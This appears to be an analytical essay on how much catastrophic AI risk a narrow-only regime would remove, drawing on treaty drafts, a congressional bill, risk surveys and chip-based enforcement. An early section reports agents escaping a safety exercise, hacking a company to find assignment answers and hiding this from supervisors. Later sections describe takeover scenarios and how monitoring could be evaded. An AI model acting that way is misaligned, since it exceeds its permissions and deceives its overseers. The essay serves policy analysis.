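# How much catastrophic risk a narrow-only AI regime would remove

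## What would a narrow-only regime forbid, and what would it allow?

A narrow-only regime is a set of national laws and an international agreement that would forbid general AI above a set level and allow AI systems that work in a single domain. Hospitals could still use software that reads X-rays, and car makers could still sell self-driving cars, but no company or government could build a machine able to do most of the work that human minds do. Supporters expect this to prevent the worst outcomes of AI, including human extinction, while keeping most of the benefits.

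How much risk the regime would remove depends on whether enforcement fails, a government builds general AI in secret, specialist systems gradually become general, or permitted systems do great harm without becoming general. All of these depend on where legislators draw the line between permitted and banned systems, and the proposals published since 2025 draw it in quite different places.

### Kinds of system and kinds of disaster

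A narrow system, however capable, performs well only in one domain or a small set of related tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman at Go but can do nothing else. General AI can do most kinds of cognitive work at about human level or above. The large models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the nearest examples, and people disagree about whether they already qualify. Superintelligence is general AI that is substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has publicly shown such a system, but a single one would outdo the best physicists, programmers, generals and salespeople at their own work.

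An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Agents can be narrow, like a bot that bids in online auctions, or general. In 2026 more than a thousand general agents at OpenAI escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to the assignment they were working on, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In messages to one another, the agents acknowledged that this went against their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide it. This is an example of what researchers call misalignment, when an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend.

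A catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity or does damage of similar scale. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a fifth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that humanity can "probably" survive war, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state oppression. They think the irreversible danger comes from AI systems capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. This distinction depends heavily on how likely humanity is to survive the other threats, and they give no number for that.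 If they are right, a ban on general AI could remove nearly all of the existential risk from AI and still leave much of the catastrophic risk.

### A line drawn by properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would have governments forbid AGI and superintelligence. He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the most capable humans in autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), each a matter of degree. He uses these properties in place of "human-level AI," a poor basis for a law because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities.

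An AI system is easier to keep in check if it lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence. A highly intelligent model with wide knowledge that only answers questions leaves a person to decide what to do with the answers. A highly intelligent, autonomous system that knows only protein chemistry cannot run a company or plan a war, and people can outwit a general, autonomous system that is not very intelligent. None of these checks applies to a system with all three properties. It can replace a worker instead of helping one, and Aguirre expects that it would also improve itself until nobody could control it.

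Aguirre is least troubled by systems with only one of the three properties. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on what to build instead, gives examples of autonomy alone (an auction bot), generality alone (a small language model) and capability alone (AlphaGo). Systems with two properties also stay legal, but they carry more risk and need far more management. The permitted systems include "oracles", which are clever and general but passive, and even general systems that reach human level but don't exceed it. Aguirre requires that people make the important decisions themselves, and that any system that acts on its own come with a guarantee, meaning a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe the figure. Engineers already provide such figures for other safety-critical machines. For AI, Aguirre hopes to get them from mathematical proof, such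 as a proof that a human can always shut the program down. At the time of writing, he thought this feasible only for simple properties of quite short programs.

This is looser than the name "narrow-only" suggests, and it has two weaknesses. The first is that autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add afterwards, because a developer can wrap a passive model in software that lets it act, check the result and act again. Aguirre notes that AI companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". A law that permits an intelligent, general, passive model therefore permits most of what a developer would need to build a forbidden one. The second is that he also allows composite systems, in which several components, none of them close to AGI, together become highly general and highly capable. Safety then depends on human control of the whole system, since the individual components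 no longer limit what it can do.

Aguirre acknowledges that dangers would remain. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon today must fund a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal, but a sufficiently capable tool could replace the team. He also expects mass impersonation, personalised manipulation, large job losses and a concentration of power in a few companies or governments. He says "a clear...maybe" to whether society could manage all this, and only for tools about as powerful as the best systems in March 2025, when the essay was written. Models have advanced a great deal since, so anyone who relies on his answer now needs to say whether it still applies to current systems.

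### A line drawn by training compute

Regulators cannot measure autonomy or intelligence directly, so drafters limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Aguirre calls for hard caps on training compute and on the computation that models use once they are running. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and would have to train under monitoring. Anyone could train below 10^22 without approval. The ban would cover any new model trained on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

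A compute limit restricts how much computation can go into training a model, but not how many kinds of task the model can do. A chatbot trained with 10^23 operations is a weak general-purpose system, and it would be legal with approval. Scher and colleagues explicitly exempt application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars, to protect specialist work. They leave open how an inspector would tell a specialist model from a general one in a hard case.

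The treaty would also forbid a good deal of research, which its drafters regret but consider unavoidable. Without a research ban, a fixed cap on computation would permit more capable models every year as algorithms improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year, and sometimes it falls much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it roughly sevenfold. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which might need far fewer chips and so escape a compute limit.

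The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, also sets a compute threshold, ten times the treaty's. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would pause work on systems that take 10^25 operations or more to train. Both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall below that threshold. If research continued and algorithms became three times more efficient each year, then in just over two years (3^2.1 ≈ 10) a developer who stayed under the treaty's limit could train a system as capable as one that takes 10^25 operations today.

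The two texts also differ in how long their limits last. The bill's pause ends once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The treaty is meant to last much longer, potentially decades, until certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research. But it still only postpones general AI, and it removes risk to the extent that people use the time to learn to build it safely.

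### A line drawn by capability

The permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill instead forbids abilities directly, though its wording has changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that somebody could easily modify to that point. According to Stan, the text they introduced three weeks later covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Each version also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it meets the first test.

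A model that equals people at writing, programming, legal research and much else fits the summary's definition, but it fits the later one only if it surpasses people over most of the range of human thought. A ban based on the summary's definition would therefore come close to banning general AI at human level, while one based on the later definition would be closer to a ban on superintelligence alone. Even the later definition sets a lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires a substantial lead over people at nearly everything.

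The introduced bill would also ban systems short of superintelligence if they show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside the company that made it.

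In November 2026, Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason that this already describes AI in use. The first trait on the list is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. The sponsors had stated in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Schlangen concedes that people can argue over how much acceleration is "great", but says the word "automate" doesn't depend on degree. By the sponsors' own description, then, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models.

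This reading of the text is hard to fault. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true because weaker and more specialised models would pass, but the strongest general models would not. A better reply is that, under the September summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might keep a model in service by removing the capability at issue. It is doubtful that anyone can do this reliably. A model that merely refuses to show a capability still has it, and Scher and colleagues point out that users can fairly easily craft inputs that get past developers' safeguards.

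Some supporters will not see this as an objection. Casar wants Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", in the words of *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, and he clearly thinks some existing models are close to that point or past it. But asking a legislature to recall existing models is very different from asking it to ban a future one. Even as a ban on superintelligence, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

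The bill's list of traits might also cover some narrow systems. A system that can only design toxins might well count as one that helps to design chemical weapons. Lawyers could dispute this, because the bill describes a precursor as something that "could lead to" superintelligence. If the broad reading prevailed, the bill would cover some dangers that a ban on general systems alone would not.

Loose use of the word "superintelligence" adds to the difficulty, because a treaty that didn't define it could mean almost anything. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a November 2026 notice from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Samuel Hammond applies "super intelligence" to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions. By that standard, superintelligence has already arrived. Roll Call reported that President Trump has announced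 he will call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" sounds fake to him.

### Three strengths of regime

A regime can have one of three strengths, whatever its method. A superintelligence ban forbids only systems far beyond human ability. A human-level ban forbids new general AI at about human level or above. A strict rule allows only narrow systems.

| Regime | General models already in use | Main risks left in place |
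|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Stay in use; developers may improve them up to the limit | Misuse and misalignment of human-level general AI, AI that automates AI research, concentration of power, harm from narrow systems |
| Human-level ban | Stay in use; developers may not build stronger ones | Misuse and misalignment of existing general models, concentration of power, harm from narrow systems |
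| Strict rule | Providers withdraw them | Harm from narrow systems, including their use to seize power; surviving copies of general models |

None of the three proposals is a strict rule. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is a human-level ban in its aim, which is to halt progress before anyone creates general AI that could automate AI research. Aguirre's scheme lies between a superintelligence ban and a human-level ban, because it permits human-level generality if the system lacks either autonomy or superhuman skill. The Sanders–Casar bill is close to a superintelligence ban in its main definition, but its list of traits would lead it to treat the most capable existing models about as harshly as a strict rule would.

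Lowering the permitted level of general AI increases the covered share, which is the part of total AI risk that can occur only if someone builds general AI beyond that level. Under a superintelligence ban, the covered share includes a takeover that only a superintelligence could carry out, but not an attack that a terrorist group plans with a human-level model or an accident involving thousands of human-level agents working together. Under a strict rule, it also includes the attack and the accident.

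A superintelligence ban's second weakness is leakage, the chance that forbidden general AI arrives despite the regime. The ban permits human-level AI researchers, which would be the most useful tool for breaking it. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems conduct AI research themselves, substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years. A government that broke the agreement at that stage would already be close to superintelligence, and other governments would have little time to react. Casar has since moved towards addressing this problem. Schlangen reports that in November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a law would forbid a process instead of a level of ability. It would make the superintelligence ban harder to break, but it would not remove the risks from human-level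 systems already in service.

### Freezing or withdrawing the models in use

A few years ago legislators could have banned general AI before it existed. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems matched typical humans on a wide variety of tasks. Hammond notes that by November 2026 frontier models were making mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon, for a few hundred dollars. People use these models every day for all kinds of work. A strict narrow-only rule would have to take them away, while a human-level ban would have to allow them but block their successors.

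Scher and colleagues chose the freeze. Under their treaty, existing models keep running, and inspectors check that nobody is using the chips to train new ones. The public and companies give up much less than they would under withdrawal, and Scher and colleagues present the freeze as a compromise between safety and political viability. But a freeze preserves whatever models exist on the day it begins. In the draft, published in late 2025, they warn that the halt must come before anyone trains a system that could cause catastrophe simply by being run. After that point, they write, governments would have to control running models as well as training them.

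The point may already have been reached. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Schlangen, METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. This shows that a freeze agreed now would leave in use systems that already speed up the work the treaty is supposed to stop. METR's finding doesn't show that current models can do the research alone, and it is no evidence that they could cause a catastrophe. A freeze would also not completely fix the models' abilities, because a model can do better with more computation per question, and users can give it better tools.

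Withdrawal deals with this more thoroughly, but supporters of narrow AI tend to understate what people would lose. Aguirre argues that humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by forgoing AGI, and points out that some of the most capable systems, such as those for speech, images and scientific prediction, are already narrow. But he counts general oracles among the tools that people would keep. A strict rule would remove those too, so his argument that little would be lost only partly supports it.

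Withdrawal would also be incomplete. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but the makers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloaded them still has a working copy. A law could make possession a crime, but it could not recover those copies. Aguirre observes that users can generally strip the safeguards from such models.

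The residual narrow risk, the risk that permitted systems still pose while the regime holds, depends on whether the regime is a strict rule or a freeze. Under a strict rule, it comes only from specialist systems, such as tools that help design pathogens or military software that misreads an attack. Under a freeze, it also includes harmful uses of today's general models, such as hacking or getting help with weapons, and any harm those models might do against their users' wishes.

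## How much of the estimated risk comes from general AI?

A ban on general AI can prevent only the disasters that require general AI. Most people who publish a probability of disaster don't say how much of it depends on such systems, so any estimate of the share a ban could prevent relies on a few surveys.

### The 2020 survey of scenarios

The most direct evidence comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to give a probability to each of five explanations and to "other".

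Three of the explanations involve misaligned AI. In the hostile-superintelligence scenario, a single system quickly becomes able to dominate the world and leaves little of what people value. In the influence-seeking scenario, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and humanity loses control once those systems are capable enough. In the slower scenario of easy-to-measure goals, AI systems optimize for numbers that stand in for what people want, and people permanently lose some of their say over the future. Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, gives the example of a robot police officer that is ordered to cut the crime rate and makes crimes harder to report. The other two explanations are a war between humans that would not have ended in existential catastrophe without AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

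The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The median total for the three misaligned-AI scenarios was 50%. This is more than the sum of their separate medians, because a respondent who found one scenario convincing might give it 40% and the other two very little. The 50% is the better figure to use, since it adds up each respondent's answers before taking the median.

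Respondents disagreed, even though the scenarios had similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant picking answers at random. Astral Codex Ten also reported that people in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave somewhat more to failures of alignment, a difference of roughly 10% versus 15%. A sample with more people in policy would therefore have produced a lower covered share.

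The scenarios also overlap. A government might start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and a misaligned system might provoke one. Respondents had to put such a case under one label, and it isn't obvious which they chose.

The definition of an AI catastrophe is a bigger problem. Clarke and colleagues included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. If nobody has built general AI by 2050 and civilisation is then destroyed by a nuclear war that a well-behaved general AI would have prevented, this definition counts the war as a catastrophe due to AI. When a reader raised this case, Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include it, but one respondent remembered having been unsure. The ambiguity matters much more for a narrow-only regime than in most discussions of AI risk, because a ban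 on general AI would help to cause that war.

The answers also predate ChatGPT and every general agent now in use, so they show what a small group of specialists thought in 2020. The closest thing to a recent repeat is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which asked 241 language models, rather than people, for the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI and for the most likely primary cause. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers about the cause, competitive pressure between companies or states 10%, accidents inside organisations 1%, and malicious use almost none.

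This result deserves little weight, although taken literally it puts nearly all of the risk in the covered share. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect their training data, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The question also allowed only one answer. If a model rated loss of control as slightly more likely than misuse, it would choose loss of control every time, and the result would show no misuse.

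### Estimates with and without a cause

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated about a 5% chance by 2070 of a catastrophe in which AI systems seek and gain power over humanity, and later raised this to more than 10%. Both estimates are for specific causes, and almost all of the risk they describe requires general AI, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, points out that Carlsmith's argument also applies to systems that are not fully general but have a few extremely powerful abilities. Neither figure can be used to calculate the share of total AI risk that a narrow-only regime would cover, because neither comes with a matching estimate for war, misuse and everything else AI might do.

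In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. If he is right on both counts, nearly all of the danger comes from models that nobody has released yet, and a ban on human-level AI would forbid most of them. The ban would cover the risk from those models whether they acted on their own or on somebody's orders, as long as the disaster required a forbidden system.

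Other well-known estimates combine different causes of catastrophe in ways that can't be separated. To support their treaty, Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the same figure in a list of estimates for extinction from loss of control, but notes that Amodei was also counting intentional misuse, some of which might need only today's models. Geoffrey Hinton's 50% is on the same list. Scher and colleagues also quote Yoshua Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", which doesn't specify a cause.

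*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, one randomly assigned group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Another randomly assigned group estimated the chance of the same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI.

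In Grace and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents gave extinction from loss of control at least a 10% chance, while 47% gave that much to extinction from AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the causes together. Naming a vivid cause seems to have raised the answers. A share calculated from these two questions would exceed 100%, so the data cannot be used to separate the causes.

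A later survey by the same organisation, AI Impacts, doesn't solve this. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, it reached 1,580 researchers in December 2024, and the median probability of extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10%. Globaia also points out that public estimates answer at least four different questions, from whether AI will kill everyone to whether things will go very badly.

People who disagree about the total risk from AI may still agree about the share that comes from general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Both groups counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless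 would not have qualified. One estimate is more than 160 times the other, but both groups could consistently believe, for example, that four fifths of the risk comes from general AI.

### Comparing slow and rapid progress

Asking the same people about a world with general AI and a world without it is more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes close to doing this. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panel members answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant to human workers, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The AI experts' median answers were as follows.

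| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Part of the rapid-progress risk that slow progress would avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 92% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 80% |

The last column is the difference between the two estimates divided by the larger one. For 2100, it is (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 80%. The slow world still has general-purpose assistants, so it resembles one where governments freeze AI at roughly its present level. So 80% is a first estimate of the covered share under a human-level ban.

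This estimate of general AI's share could be too high, because rapid progress would also bring better robots and specialist tools, which might account for some of the extra deaths in the rapid scenario. A ban on general AI would still allow that progress. The estimate could also be too low, because the slow scenario only describes progress until 2030. General AI could still arrive in 2045 or 2070, and some of the 2% presumably reflects this. The figure for 2030 avoids this second problem, which may be why it is higher, but the probabilities behind it are so small that a slight change in either would change the result a lot.

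The estimate also needs correcting because nobody knows whether progress will be rapid or slow. If those are the only two possibilities and *p* is the probability of rapid progress, the average risk by 2100 is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, percentage points. Keeping progress slow would remove 8*p* of this. The covered share is therefore 8*p* ÷ (2 + 8*p*), which is 50% if rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, 67% at even odds and 80% if it is certain. AI is already speeding up AI research in late 2026, so the true share is more likely to be in the upper half of this range.

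The institute's 2022 tournament gave a similar result. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their figure when they assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070. So the superforecasters thought that most of the risk depended on general AI, even though they considered the total risk small.

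A 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of biosecurity and biology experts allows a similar comparison for human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Language models would then account for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, again 80%. But the experts were considering abilities they expected in the near term. If models already have these abilities when a freeze begins, the added risk remains and falls outside the covered share.

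### Sorting the scenarios

The comparison of slow and rapid progress gives a total but doesn't show which disasters contribute to it. Sorting the 2020 scenarios can show this, using three groups: those that require general AI, those that general AI makes worse, and those that narrow systems are enough to cause.

The hostile superintelligence and influence-seeking AI scenarios clearly require general AI. To take control of the future from governments, armies and companies, a system must combine strategy, persuasion and technical skill, so a system that excelled only at chemistry could not do so. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* describes the agents in these scenarios as better than a human at many economically valuable tasks, including making strategic decisions.

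The scenario of easy-to-measure goals belongs mostly in the middle group. A society could do itself great harm with many separate specialist programs, each maximising a crude target in lending, policing or news. But people would still write the laws and run the ministries, and they could replace a harmful program. It is much harder to see how humanity would permanently lose that ability unless general systems had taken over governing.

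War also belongs in the middle group. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers it the biggest threat that doesn't involve an AI takeover, because wars have clear routes to mass destruction. Some of the routes he describes need only narrow systems, such as automated command software that miscalculates. Others require general AI, or at least a race to build it. If governments believe whoever gets general AI first will dominate everyone else, a rival's lead becomes a reason to attack, and a ban that everyone trusted would remove that reason.

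Misuse falls into all three groups. A specialist design tool might be enough for an attack with a new pathogen. General AI would make many attacks easier because, as AI Impacts notes, groups with widely hated aims usually lack skilled labour, and general AI would let them buy it. Some misuse requires general AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned general AI might disempower humanity, while a perfectly obedient one would give the few people in charge of it more power than anyone can be trusted with. Treating all misuse as outside a ban's reach would therefore understate the share of risk that the ban covers.

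The "Other" category is harder to assess because it covers whatever respondents wrote in. Martin, who had access to all the descriptions, found that they included breakdowns of automated infrastructure, the slow erosion of values and institutions, and AI systems that run bureaucracies without human oversight. Some respondents also described variations on the three misaligned-AI scenarios. A reasonable guess is that between a third and two thirds of this category depends on general AI.

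The table weights each scenario based on the survey. The three misaligned-AI scenarios equally split 50 points, the median respondent's total for them. "Other" gets 25, its mean in the survey, and war and misuse share the rest. The fractions in the third column are judgements, and no survey has measured them.

| Scenario | Weight | Fraction that needs general AI | Covered points |
|---|---|---|---|
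| Hostile superintelligence and influence-seeking AI | 33 | All | 33 |
| Easy-to-measure goals | 17 | Half to all | 8–17 |
| War | 12.5 | A quarter to a half | 3–6 |
| Misuse | 12.5 | Two fifths to four fifths | 5–10 |
| Other | 25 | A third to two thirds | 8–17 |
| Total | 100 | | 57–83 |

The lower total is probably too pessimistic, because it uses the low fraction in every row. The 100 points also include catastrophes that general AI would have prevented, which distorts the result because these are a downside of the ban, not part of the risk from building AI. If they made up 8 of the points that a ban does not cover, removing them would raise the upper total from 83 of 100 to 83 of 92, or 90%.

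### Catastrophe instead of extinction

Clarke and colleagues asked only about existential catastrophes. Narrow systems are more likely to cause smaller catastrophes, because killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than killing everyone or permanently ending human control. The share of risk that a narrow-only regime covers should therefore fall as the definition of catastrophe widens to include smaller ones.

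The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel provides a rough check for less severe harms. It expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Slow progress would thus avoid only about 34% of the losses expected with rapid progress, compared with 80% of the risk of mass death. Criminals already steal a great deal with existing tools, and general AI would add to those losses.

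The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause a single event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Experts most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. An error in the software that runs a power grid can happen without general AI, and today's general models can already break into computers. A ban on human-level AI would therefore leave much of this risk in place.

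*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat higher threshold for catastrophic harm, and its definitions can easily mislead. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously over several rounds and saw each other's reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. Their estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power and about 17% for misalignment.

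The categories overlap heavily, so adding these estimates up would not give a reliable figure for misalignment's share, which would come out quite small. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, and Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helps to make a biological weapon could belong there or under weapons. They also did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 disasters would happen, and the disasters are probably correlated.

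The study's threshold for catastrophic harm is a larger problem still. It was set at, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be roughly 800 times as deadly as one that killed a million people. The study therefore shows that experts take weapons and concentrated power about as seriously as misalignment over five years and at this scale, but not that narrow systems account for most of the risk of a disaster that kills a large part of humanity.

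### When slow harm counts

Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe need not be one decisive event. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over a long period, until a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include misinformation, loss of privacy, biased decisions, malicious use and economic instability. She compares the process to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do permanent damage.

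This scenario does not require general AI. Recommendation software, facial recognition and today's chatbots can all contribute, and a freeze would keep all of them. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of the AI researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed. But the question did not separate likelihood from severity, so they may have found it especially likely without thinking it especially disastrous.

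The effect on the covered share depends on how much risk the slow route adds. Suppose the share is 80% without the slow route, or 80 points of risk out of 100. If the slow route adds 25 points and a ban on general AI prevents a quarter of them, the share falls to (80 + 6.25) ÷ 125, or 69%. If it adds 50 points and the ban still prevents a quarter, the share falls to 62%. Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities, so either figure is possible.

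The smaller addition seems more realistic. Martin rates this sort of decay as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because he sees no obvious path from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe. He admits that his ratings rest on intuition, but the missing path is still a gap in the argument. Societies have recovered from very deep crises before, so the argument needs a reason why this one would be permanent.

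Slow harm also depends partly on general AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected no real change by 2040 in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. If AI progress was rapid, however, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight democracies in that group would become authoritarian. A ban that kept progress slow would presumably prevent some of this, so the estimate that a ban covers a quarter of slow harm may be a little low.

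### A range for the covered share

A defensible estimate is that a ban on human-level AI would cover 55% to 80% of the catastrophic risk, with 70% as the best single figure. The upper end is the panel's 80%, which assumes that rapid progress would otherwise be certain. If the odds of rapid progress are even, the share is 67%. If a fifth of the added risk under rapid progress also comes from better specialist tools, the share falls to 53%, but the general AI that might still arrive after 2030 under slow progress raises it again. To put the share below 50%, someone would have to think that rapid progress is unlikely or that specialist tools cause most of the additional deaths. Developments in 2026 make the first view hard to maintain.

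The range should be higher for existential catastrophe, about 65% to 90%, with a central estimate of 80%. The scenarios that most clearly threaten permanent loss of control also most clearly need general AI. Sorting the 2020 answers gave 57% to 83%, and removing the catastrophes that general AI would have prevented raises both ends. A figure above 90% would imply that war, engineered pathogens and slow decay are almost irrelevant to humanity's long-term survival, and few of the people surveyed treated them that way.

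Both ranges are based on a few medians and on the judgement of people who have never seen the events they are forecasting. They also assume that models already in use when the ban begins are not very dangerous. The covered share would be somewhat higher under a strict rule. It would be lower, perhaps much lower, under a superintelligence ban, because that would still permit systems that match the best humans, as in the panel's rapid scenario.

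## How well could the rules be enforced, and for how long?

A ban removes the share of the risk it covers only while it holds. Even if every government declared all its data centres, inspectors might miss a forbidden training run, better algorithms might make a legal run as dangerous as a forbidden one, or a government might leave the agreement.

### From the chip register to the approved run

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted controls AI by controlling chips, which are expensive, physical and made by very few companies. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register the location, number and type of the chips, with serial numbers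 where they exist, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would have few places to watch, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those chips require. China's growing domestic industry makes tracking chips somewhat harder.

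Inspectors would check that the chips in a declared data centre do what their owner says. They could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They would mainly need to tell training from inference, which is the ordinary use of a finished model. With 2025 algorithms, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow connections between chips, which would let a company serve a chatbot but not train a new one. A training method that needed less communication would defeat this restriction.

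Medium-sized runs, which the treaty permits with approval, would get closer attention. The developer would submit all the code and data and an estimate of the total computation. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Without such a list, a developer could test a new, much more efficient algorithm in a run of legal size. Officials could also ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the run if the model's abilities worried them.

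The International Atomic Energy Agency already does routine monitoring on this scale, watching more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras. But its inspectors look for a physical material, while AI inspectors would have to establish what a computation was for.

### What inspectors could verify today

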